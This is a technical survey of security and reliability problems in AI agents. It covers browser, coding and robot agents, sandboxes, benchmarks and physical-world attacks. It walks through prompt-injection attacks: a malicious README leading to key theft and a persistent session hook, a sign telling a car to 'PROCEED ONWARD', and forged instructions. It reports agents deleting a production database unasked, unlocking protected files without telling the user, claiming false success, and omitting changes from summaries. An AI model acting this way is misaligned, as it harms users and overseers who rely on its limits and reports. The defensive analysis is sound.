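The main objection to all these designs is that many useful tasks depend on what strangers have written. A user may ask an agent to follow the set-up steps in a supplier's e-mail or fix the fault described in a customer's report, and the request alone doesn't specify which actions are necessary. The agent can't do the job if the software prevents the e-mail or report from affecting its actions. But allowing that influence means an attacker could also direct the agent by writing one. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need every kind of content with full permissions, and leave these to future work.

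One defence is to let strangers influence the agent's choice but limit the harm that choice can do. Reviews may determine which kettle the agent buys, but not the price limit, the number of orders or the delivery address. This works well when a few fixed limits cover the serious harm, but not when a permitted action can itself do the damage. For example, an agent allowed to answer e-mail could put a secret in its reply. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that after reading untrusted text, an agent could enter a restricted mode in which it can't leave the page. But the Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated could send data out through the site's own chat, so staying on the site would not necessarily prevent it.

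Another option is to ask the user, which most of these designs do at some point. The protection then depends on how people answer. With INTACT, none of the attacks in Iqbal's test succeed if users refuse every malicious request it shows them. At most 6.4% succeed if users approve half of those requests, and at most 12.8% if they approve all of them.

Iqbal counted the requests but did not measure how people respond to them. Nikolić and colleagues assume that users won't approve malicious text, and Lee, Chang and colleagues designed a confirmation screen without testing it. None of this work shows whether people review confirmations carefully. Even careful review may not be enough, because a request can leave out what the user needs to know, as happened with Claude in Chrome's requests for permission to click.

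Most requests users see will also be harmless. In Iqbal's tests without attacks, 112 of the 1,091 tasks required consent. Of these, 58 involved cookie notices and similar dialogs, and 22 involved a site's own content on a second web address. A user who mainly sees requests like these has good reason to start approving them out of habit. ceLLMate avoids some of this by asking about the limits once, before the agent has read anything hostile, but the user still has to notice when a proposed limit is broader than the task requires.

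The remaining option is to use an agent that does less. For example, an agent could summarise kettle reviews without being able to buy anything, and the user could then choose a kettle and have a second agent buy it without reading the reviews. Splitting the job this way is less convenient, but a stranger's text can't lead to a purchase unless the user chooses the product. It helps much less when the user asks an agent to do whatever a supplier's e-mail says, because the user would have to read the e-mail and choose the steps, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

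## Agents with a command line: files, packages and operating-system sandboxes

Splitting the work between a reading agent and an acting agent is even less practical in programming, where the same task involves reading strangers' text and running commands. To get a downloaded program working, a coding agent reads the instructions that came with it, installs the other software the program needs, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work roughly like this.

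*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a permission system for coding agents, sorts the effects of their tools into reading files, writing files and running commands. Running commands is the broadest category, because a single unrestricted command can read stored passwords, contact any server, rewrite a project's history or install software. Desktop operating systems have long protected one user's files from other users, but they do much less to protect a user's files from programs that user starts. They have no close equivalent of browsers' same-origin policy, so an agent's command, which runs with the user's permissions, can usually open anything the user can. On a developer's computer, that often includes keys to other machines, cloud accounts and private code.

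A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't inspect what the resulting program does once it is running. An agent with permission to run a project's tests will run whatever anyone has written into the test files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore argues for limits set by the operating system, which apply to every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly.

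### From a README to the next session

Suppose a user downloads a small open-source program that tracks kettle prices and asks a coding agent to get it running.

1. The agent reads the README, the file that explains how to set the program up. An attacker has contributed a line that says the program needs a certain package, with a command to install it from the attacker's own address.
2. The agent runs the command. It looks like ordinary work, but installing a package can run code that the package's author wrote.
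3. That code searches the user's files and settings for access keys.
4. It sends any keys it finds to the attacker's server.
5. It creates a configuration file in the project folder. The file contains a hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, in this case the start of each session.
6. The next day, the user starts the agent in the same folder. The harness reads the file and runs the attacker's command before the user has typed anything.

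This sequence joins two documented weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, still finds it very effective to have an agent install a malicious package, because coding agents install packages all the time. The last two steps come from a Claude Code flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). Claude Code's sandbox made one settings file read-only but left another unprotected if it didn't exist yet. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks to it, and those hooks ran outside the sandbox when the user restarted the program. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. The record listed no known exploitation in early February.

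By step 6, the attack no longer depends on the model. The usual threat model assumes that an attacker can change the environment but not the harness. But on a computer, the harness's settings are files that the agent or the code it runs may be able to write to.

Criminals have used the same kind of hook without any prompt injection. OpenSourceMalware describes Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that adds files to as many as fifty branches of every code repository the victim's GitHub account can reach. One of the files makes the editor VS Code run the worm's code, a trick that an earlier campaign had spread to more than 1,900 public repositories. Another makes Claude Code run it at the start of a session. According to WorkOS, a software company, the code in such a worm runs when a developer opens an infected project in the editor or starts an agent in it, not when they download it. Even people who open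 the project only to read the source are therefore at risk.

Harnesses commonly show a prompt for the user to confirm that they trust a project before anything from it runs, but this check has also failed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review published in July, describes two flaws in older versions of Claude Code. Before the user had accepted the trust prompt, one flaw allowed a project's code to run, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including Anthropic access keys. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed this by not reading a project's configuration until the user had decided. That closes the timing gap, but a developer whose own project has been infected by a worm will probably still choose to trust it.

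### Four kinds of sandbox

An execution sandbox limits the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach. The main kinds differ in how much of the operating system they leave exposed, and especially in how they treat its kernel, the core that controls files, memory and devices. Other programs request access to these through system calls. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug can take over the whole machine.

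| Kind of sandbox | What it isolates | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and process permissions, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux | Chosen folders, processes and network connections | The kernel and much of the installed software | Little running time, but the rules have to be exact |
| Container, such as Docker | The program's view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | Someone has to build the container and keep it up to date |
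| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Most system calls, which a substitute kernel handles | A smaller part of the kernel | Slower system calls, and some software doesn't run |
| Small virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | More memory and a longer start |

Anthropic uses three of the four approaches. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that Claude.ai uses gVisor, while Claude Code uses file and process permissions when it runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic chose permissions for Claude Code partly to avoid the overhead of starting and managing a container. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people less likely to be able to judge a shell command, uses a virtual machine.

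NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents that run arbitrary code. It argues that the time a virtual machine adds is often modest compared with the time the model takes to respond. It prefers gVisor to sandboxes that share the host's kernel completely, but warns that gVisor's protection may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

A sandbox restricts only the parts of the agent that run inside it. In Cowork sessions on the user's own device, according to Anthropic's help pages, shell commands and code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine, but the agent's main loop runs directly on the device. The loop fetches web pages and reads and writes files in the folders the user has connected, and a permission system in the application limits what it can do. NVIDIA finds that many products similarly sandbox shell commands but run hooks, add-on scripts and connections to local tools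 outside the sandbox.

Poor configuration can also undo the protection. Rashidi's review includes tests in which capable models escaped from containers that researchers had deliberately configured badly. The products have bugs too. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, contestants demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required an attack to start from something like a web page or repository during ordinary use, and to cross a security boundary. They excluded attacks that only got a model to say something forbidden, and attacks on an agent whose user had switched its permissions off.

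### NVIDIA's controls and the attack they would stop

A stronger kernel boundary wouldn't have prevented most of the kettle-tracker attack, because the package's code needed no kernel bug to find a key in a readable file or write to a folder where the agent was allowed to work. NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network connections, on writing outside the project folder, and on changing configuration files. It also recommends keeping secrets away from the agent, but doesn't treat this as mandatory.

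| Control | Effect on the traced attack | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only to approved network addresses | Stops the download in step 2 if its address isn't approved, and blocks the theft in step 4 | Data sent through an approved address |
| Don't write outside the project folder | Doesn't stop step 5, because the new file is inside the folder | Harmful changes within the project |
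| Don't write to agent configuration files anywhere | Stops step 5, so step 6 never happens | Configuration that was already hostile when the user downloaded it |
| Keep secrets out of the sandbox | Leaves little to find in step 3 | Any key that the task itself requires |

The second control does stop a close variant of the attack. If the package's code could write anywhere, it could put its command in the file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, or replace a common program such as Python with a malicious copy. The attacker's code could then run even if the agent never started again.

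File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

NVIDIA's rules bar the agent from changing configuration files even if the user approves, so the user has to edit them by hand. For most other forbidden actions, the user may grant an exception, but only for one occasion. Saving approvals is risky because approval of a harmless change to a start-up file would also cover a later, malicious one. Because people tire of frequent requests, the January guidance uses fixed rules for most decisions and reserves user approval for unusual cases.

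NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials, then supplying only those the task needs. Ideally, a separate program issues a short-lived token, and the agent never handles a permanent key. Programmers have often stored keys in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. That is reasonable when only the programmer's own code runs there, but an agent can print all its environment variables with one command.

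In NVIDIA's later tests of several agents, the red team found keys in project files, command histories and environment variables. Where the network was locked down, the team had to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still extracted some credentials by persuading the agent to display them in the chat. This requires being able to talk to the agent, which an attacker who writes a README usually can't do. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so its findings are more useful for choosing controls than for estimating how much each one helps.

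A sandboxed agent can also cause damage through the work it delivers. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package replaced a project's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Codex had no internet access during the task, but it followed the new instructions, added an unwanted delay to the user's program and left the change out of the summary.

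OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk, because a malicious package can already run its own code, and NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. The argument is strong when the package is part of the finished program, since its code will then run wherever the program does. But the agent's edits would remain after somebody removed the package, and a reviewer might trust them more because they look like the developer's own work.

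### A valid key and a deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent did serious damage without any attacker. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the resulting outage at 30 hours.

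Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The article reports that the agent found a Railway access token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces that problem to staging, the separate copy of a service that developers use for testing.

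Two decisions about the surrounding systems made the mistake much worse. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Railway admits that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's servers also deleted a volume immediately when a program sent the request to them directly, whereas a person who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to undo it.

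Railway recovered all the data. It says that the backups had only appeared to be gone, and that it keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. On 1 May, Railway announced that deletions ordered by programs would also wait 48 hours. It now delays deleting backups as well, and it promised to make each token's scope clearer.

A sandbox could have prevented the deletion by hiding the token or blocking connections to Railway. But some users want their agent to manage services on Railway, which requires both the token and the connection. Railway's servers then receive a correctly authorised request and cannot check whether the user wanted it.

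The limit can be stated in the notation of the previous section, where A(g) was the set of actions that the user's request g calls for. A sandbox doesn't check whether an action is in A(g). It checks whether

aₜ ∈ P,

where P is the set of actions that its file rules, network rules and available keys allow. Someone usually fixes P before knowing the request, so P has to cover all the tasks the agent is likely to receive. An action that is in P but not in A(g) gets through. Deleting the live database was one of these, because the token permitted it.

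The same difficulty affects network rules. Suppose the kettle-tracker agent is allowed to connect to GitHub because the user keeps the project there. The attacker can have a GitHub account too, and a rule that approves the whole site doesn't restrict which accounts can receive the data. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* lists theft through approved domains among the incidents that Anthropic disclosed about its own products in May 2026.

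Isolation is much more useful against actions that no ordinary task requires. In a controlled test at Anthropic, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect the keys to an Amazon cloud account and send them to an outside address. InfoQ reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As with the forged messages inside the browser, the attacker's instruction reached Claude as the user's request, so distinguishing the user's instructions from a stranger's text would not have helped. A file rule that hid the keys, or a network rule that blocked the address, would have stopped the theft even if Claude tried to follow the instruction.

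When an agent sometimes needs a risky action, the practical choices are to make P smaller for each task or to make mistakes reversible. Railway has taken steps toward both. Its newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to include, and offers a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab claims that with such a list, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The list rules out operations that aren't on it, but an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong service. The 48-hour delay helps if that tool deletes something and somebody notices in time, but it doesn't help if the agent sends a key or a customer's address to a stranger.

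### What researchers have measured

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, 31 of them from 2025 or 2026, and sorted them into 17 categories. Five propose or evaluate isolation, and six propose fine-grained permission systems. None of them compares the two approaches on the same attacks, so a company choosing between a virtual machine and a detailed permission system can't learn from these papers which stops more attacks or how much using both would help.

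The effect of some defences on speed is better known. IsolateGPT, which separates the outside services an agent uses from one another, added less than 30% to running time on most of the queries tested. DeltaBox can save an agent's state and return to it in under ten milliseconds. Another design wraps commands in reversible steps. Its developer tested it and reports that it intercepted every high-risk command and undid every step it tried to reverse. But restoring files in a sandbox wouldn't have brought back PocketOS's database, which was on somebody else's servers.

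Denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent may not run, are often fragile. A project called ShellSieve collected 1,709 of them from GitHub, had a language model suggest other commands with the same effect as the banned ones, and ran the suggestions in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Because real developers wrote these lists, the result is better evidence of current practice than an attack on a researcher's own example would be.

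Rashidi wants developers of both isolation and permission systems to test their designs against ShellSieve's bypasses. These tests would be most informative for permission systems that have to recognise dangerous commands. A virtual machine applies the same limits to a command whether or not it is disguised, because it doesn't try to recognise dangerous ones. NVIDIA similarly treats command lists as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

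The permission papers test whether software enforces a policy, but none examines what happens when the person who writes the policy makes a mistake. PocketOS's token was a mistake of this kind, and Railway's servers enforced its permissions correctly. Another study in the review, of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and approving its actions constantly. That choice gives them a strong incentive to grant too much access.

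Rashidi didn't repeat any of the experiments in the reviewed papers. The search wasn't exhaustive, and eight of the categories contain only one paper, so work that seems to be missing may exist outside the review.

One paper measured how often agents take steps that nobody requested on harmless tasks with no attacker involved. It covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took such steps substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

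Rashidi suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence itself rather than working out the limits from the task. The tasks may instead have left their limits unclear, so the sentence gave the agent information it couldn't have inferred. Either way, users can't count on an agent to stay within limits they haven't stated. None of the permission systems in the review has been tested on these runs. Replaying the runs would show how many of the extra steps each system would have blocked.

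## Errors, unfamiliar states and pages that change

Agents also fail for ordinary reasons. If the kettle shop's server is overloaded and returns an error page, a person would reload it. An agent might do the same, or it might report that the task is impossible or carry on as if the page had loaded. A cookie notice that covers a button, a redesigned checkout, an expired login or a delivery date in another country's format can cause similar trouble.

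### Tests that always start clean

Most benchmarks leave these problems out, because their results are comparable only if every agent faces the same conditions. OSWorld, for example, has 369 computer tasks. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes how its software prepares each one: it restores a virtual machine from a saved snapshot, downloads the files the task needs and opens the right programs. In the notation of the agent's loop, every run of a task starts from the same state s₁, and almost nothing else happens while the agent works. If s* is the prepared state, the score estimates

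Pr(success | s₁ = s*, w = 0).

A user's computer may start with a full disk or a half-finished document on the screen, and the benchmark score doesn't show how the agent would cope. Results can vary even from a clean start. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated the same OSWorld tasks with the same model and found that an agent may fail a task it has already completed once.

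### Adding faults to existing benchmarks

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks without rewriting them or changing the agent's code. It is a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent and the website, and it can delay a page or replace it with an error page before the agent receives it.

The researchers tested agents against a network error, a server error, and a ten-second delay in loading the scripts that make buttons work. They ran a different agent on each of three benchmarks, and all three agents used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed, including in runs where the agent's instructions included advice to refresh the page after an error.

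| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | With advice | Server error | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks, copied sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks, copied sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks, live sites) | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from about 13 steps to 3, because the agent tended to declare the task impossible immediately. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, and it could often continue from there. Delayed scripts did little harm on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but more on WebArena's copied sites, which load few.

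The advice to refresh restored nearly all of WebVoyager's success, so some of this fragility may be easy to fix. But in the paper's text, the gain after server errors is given as only 0.25%, which contradicts the paper's table. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may refresh an error page without being told.

An agent can safely refresh a page while it is only reading. But if the connection fails just after the agent presses "Place order", the order may have gone through without the agent receiving the confirmation. Retrying could then place a second order. Some services prevent this by attaching a unique number to each request and ignoring repeats with the same number, but an agent can't add that protection to a shop that lacks it.

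### Rotated screens and lost taps

Phone agents have the same trouble with altered screens. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed one condition in each of the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld. Some changes affected what the agent saw, such as the font size, the screen's orientation or the local date format. Others interrupted it with a notification or permission request, or delayed or discarded its taps.

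The researchers tested eight open-source agents. Six of them, from the GUI-Owl family, completed 43% to 68% of tasks under normal conditions and 26% to 48% under altered ones. Larger models didn't necessarily cope better. The 32-billion-parameter version of the original GUI-Owl fell from 65% to 42%, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 64% to 48%. The largest fall in the paper, 36 points, is less certain because the researchers took that model's normal score from its developers' paper.

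Discarded taps did the least damage, because the agents usually repeated a tap that had no visible effect. When the layout changed, the same habit kept them tapping where the button used to be, sometimes dozens of times. In other runs, an agent assumed a discarded tap had worked and declared success on a screen that had never changed. Some agents treated a pop-up as part of the task and followed its screens until they ran out of steps, while others correctly closed it but then lost track of the original task.

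Liu, Da and colleagues then added a check before every action, in which the same model looks for these four problems. With one agent, the check cut failures from 60 to 50 under altered conditions and from 44 to 35 under normal ones. The agents therefore make some of these mistakes even when nothing unusual happens.

Agents vary widely in how well they handle visual disturbances. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), these disturbances lowered scores by 6.6% for Claude Computer Use, 41.4% for Browser-Use and 62.5% for the phone agent AppAgent. The agents that click at screen coordinates lost less than most agents that choose elements from the page's structure, but according to the paper, this difference in design doesn't fully explain the results.

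### Copied and live websites

It is hard to tell how much worse agents do on live websites than on copies of them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of online shops, reports that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. It adds that failures on live sites can come from the agent's limits or the site's restrictions, and the two are hard to separate.

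Websites can cause a large share of an agent's failures. In *WebHarbor*'s (2026) experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live sites, and 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. If sites block 38% of tasks and an agent completes 80% of the rest, it scores only about 50%.

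Scores from different benchmarks don't settle the question either. In Kara and colleagues' tests without faults, GPT-4o completed 42% of tasks on live sites and 12% on WebArena's copies, but the tasks, harnesses and scoring methods differed. A fair comparison would use the same tasks on a live site and on a copy made the same day, and count blocked tasks separately.

Researchers can test some of the differences under controlled conditions. *TimeWarp* (2026) uses several versions of the same sites to measure the effect of redesigns. *WebPageBench* (2026) can present the same task with either a pop-up calendar or a plain date field. It also logs every action on the site. The agents tested reported success far more often than they achieved it, according to the logs.

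### Thirty steps at 98%

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. For 30 steps at 98%,

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

so about 55% of runs finish without an error. To raise that to 90%, the agent would need to get about 99.65% of its steps right.

Recovery improves these odds. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a run ends well is roughly

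(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

Repairing half the errors raises the figure from 55% to 74%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 94%. Real gains would be smaller, because repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose nine in ten runs meet no problems, while the tenth meets a redesigned site where each step fails 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 2% per step, but about 90% of runs now finish without an error. Retrying the remaining runs does little, because the site will still have its new design.

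As *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes, one early error, such as a wrong ID, can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs by hand and estimated that earlier errors seemed to lead to new ones in 20% of those in GAIA (a set of research questions), 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household) and 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop). The paper cautions that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. These later errors don't change the chance of an error-free run, since they only follow a first error, but they make recovery harder.

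Recovery also depends on whether anything alerts the agent to the problem. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but struggled when no error message appeared. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise argues that long tasks fail mainly because agents don't see their first error, though it calls its evidence on recovery "directional". By this reasoning, an agent should recover more easily from an error page than from a price that changes without notice.

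### A button that moves

A page can also change after the agent looks at it but before the agent acts. Suppose an agent that works from screenshots has to read more reviews of a kettle.

1. The harness takes a screenshot. The "Show more reviews" button is 500 pixels from the top of the page, and "Buy now" is 60 pixels above it.
2. The model spends eight seconds deciding to click "Show more reviews".
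3. After three of those seconds, a delivery notice loads at the top and pushes everything down by 60 pixels.
4. The harness clicks 500 pixels from the top, where "Buy now" is by this time, and orders the kettle.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for browser agents. Let s be the page when the agent looks, s′ the page when it acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to on page s. The flaw occurs when

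Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′).

The change can happen by accident. On the Forbes homepage, the researchers saw an advertisement load late and cover part of the area that a reader would click. An attacker who controls a page can produce the same effect with a timer. The page shows a "Continue reading" button, then a few seconds later puts a "Subscribe now" button in the same spot. The attacker doesn't need precise timing, because the model usually takes several seconds to decide. The page needs no hidden instructions, and a monitor that compares the agent's decision with its screenshot would find nothing wrong.

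Jiang and colleagues built nine pages and tested ten open-source agents on them and on five real websites. Seven agents made the mistake in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) avoided it in the five cases where elements moved or something covered them, because their harnesses click an identified element rather than a position. If that element has disappeared, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else.

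All ten agents failed when a price or stock level changed, or when a one-time login code expired. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the agents bought it after the price had risen from $500 to $700. Identifying the correct button doesn't prevent this error, because the button is still correct after the price changes. The researchers made their own pages change while the agent was planning, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary browsing.

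The same gap exists between one tool call and the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier that could have changed since, which creates an opportunity for attack but doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

A coding agent might read a script, judge it safe and then run it by name after another program has replaced the file. Claude Code had a flaw that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt, which Rashidi describes as the same kind of race. The review found only two papers devoted to the gap between checking and running, and neither tested coding agents, so there is little basis for estimating how often it affects them.

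### Checking again, and checking in one step

The simplest remedy is for the agent to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is deciding. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. When they added it to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, none of the mistakes occurred. A warning in the agent's instructions had no measurable effect.

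The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. The researchers argue that an attacker can't predict when the gap will occur. But a page's scripts can detect pointer movement, which might reveal that a click is coming. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent unnecessarily. And the monitor checks only the page, so it won't detect that the shop has sold its last kettle if the display isn't updated.

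Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into one, which removed the model's processing step between them. In a simulated version of the messaging service Slack, this cut the average gap between calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Their automatic detector was much less effective, finding 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. With all their defences together, the share of runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is probably an undercount, because people who labelled the agent's plans by hand found the flaw in 55 of 66.

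Even a short gap between checking data and writing a change can make the write unsafe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested changes to job schedules, stored data and access rights in a real database. They forced another change to arrive between the check and the write. Checking and then writing as separate steps produced unsafe results in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as not checking at all. When the database performed the check and the write as one indivisible step, none of 3,520 decisions was unsafe under the conditions they had specified.

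The choice of what to check matters too. One method refuses to write if the record's version number has changed, and it blocked 80% of the harmless changes. Another checks only the facts that make the action safe, and it blocked none of them. However, someone has to list those facts, and the method missed all five additional hazards that the list didn't cover. The version check also needs the right version number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 44% of its proposals, so Zheng and colleagues recommend that the software around the model keep the record.

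Buying a kettle would be an indivisible step if the shop's server accepted the order only when the total was still at most £40. Most browser agents can only press the button. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent make a click happen only if its target is still the same.

When these checks fail, an undo feature such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions can help, but only if the action is reversible and someone notices the mistake. Jiang and colleagues propose having a model inspect the page after each action, though they acknowledge that its judgement can vary from run to run and that each check requires another call to the model. The false claims of success in *WebPageBench* are another reason not to rely on the agent to notice its own mistakes.

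### When an error becomes a security failure

Most of these failures waste time or money, but they become security failures when the agent removes a protection to get past an obstacle. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent whose edit failed because the file was read-only. The project's instructions listed protected files. The agent correctly identified the cause, searched for other read-only files, gave itself write permission, made the edit and never told the user it had unlocked the file. In a contrasting example, an agent checked the file's permissions, changed nothing and told the user about the block.

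*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) lists this behaviour among the ways that agents respond badly to obstacles. The same entry covers copying a protected file to a place where anyone can read it, and a separate entry covers turning off the security checks on a download. An attacker could exploit this by interfering with the connection until the checks fail. If the agent turns them off and tries again, the attacker can supply a different file.

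A harness can reduce the risk by treating a refusal differently from a fault. It might let the agent retry after a timeout but require the agent to stop and ask when denied permission. The read-only setting in the coding example was a weak barrier, because a program running as a file's owner can normally remove it. A sandbox rule that the agent could not change would have stopped the edit.

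## Robots and vehicles: attacks and failures in physical settings

A sandbox can block a coding agent's command, and a backup can often restore a file that the agent has damaged. An agent that controls a robot has fewer such protections. Suppose a user asks a household robot to fill the kettle and put it back on its base. The robot repeats the same loop as any other agent:

1. Its cameras photograph the kitchen.
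2. A model turns the photographs and the request into a short movement, such as moving the gripper four centimetres to the left and closing it.
3. A controller converts the movement into commands to the motors.
4. The arm moves and touches things, and the cameras take new photographs.

An agent reading a web page receives the exact text, but steam or glare can hide a kettle's handle from a robot's camera. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a driving model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 scenarios with added sensor noise, extreme lighting and fog. The model explains its decisions, and the consistency of its explanations was a good indicator of whether its planned path was still reliable.

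The robot also has deadlines. If an arm moves at speed v and acts on a photograph that is τ seconds old, it has travelled

d = vτ

since the camera took the picture. At half a metre per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is ten centimetres, which is enough to miss the handle. Contact adds a further difficulty, because a movement that ends two centimetres too low presses the kettle into its base with whatever force the motors can supply. And nobody can undo a scald, as Railway could undo the deletion of a database.

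### Models that turn images into movement

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. Encoders convert the images and words into lists of numbers. A language model, usually a small one with fewer than seven billion parameters, combines these into "action tokens", and a decoder turns the tokens into movements. Some decoders produce the movement one token at a time, while others start with a random sequence of movements and refine it.

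Other robots use a general vision-language model to interpret the scene and output a command in words, such as "stop" or "land on the left roof", and conventional software to carry it out. Engineers can read and check the command before the robot moves, which may not be possible with a VLA.

Vision-language-action models can be fragile even without an attacker. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested them under 17 disturbances to their actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. The models were least robust to disturbed actions, and those hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds.

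### Signs that a robot obeys

Early attacks on driving software exploited flaws in its image recognition. Stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier mistake it for a different sign, and patterns resembling dirt on the road could mislead a lane-keeping system. Those systems couldn't follow written instructions, but a robot with a vision-language model can, so an attacker can use a printed sign to carry out an indirect prompt injection.

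*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on a small robot car. The researchers parked a second robot in front of the car, so the correct command was to stop, and put up a sign with words such as "PROCEED ONWARD". GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the parked robot, 93% with the sign beside it and 4% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. The researchers scored the commands that the models generated from photographs taken from the car, so these percentages don't count collisions.

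GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. One explanation described the obstacle and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, but both contributed. In a simulated emergency landing, the attacker tried to steer a drone to a crowded roof. Good wording in plain colours succeeded in 26% of cases, poor wording in well-chosen colours in 6%, and good wording in well-chosen colours in 73%. The attacker had to know the model's standing instructions and query it in advance to find effective combinations. In a separate simulation in which the drone actually flew, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

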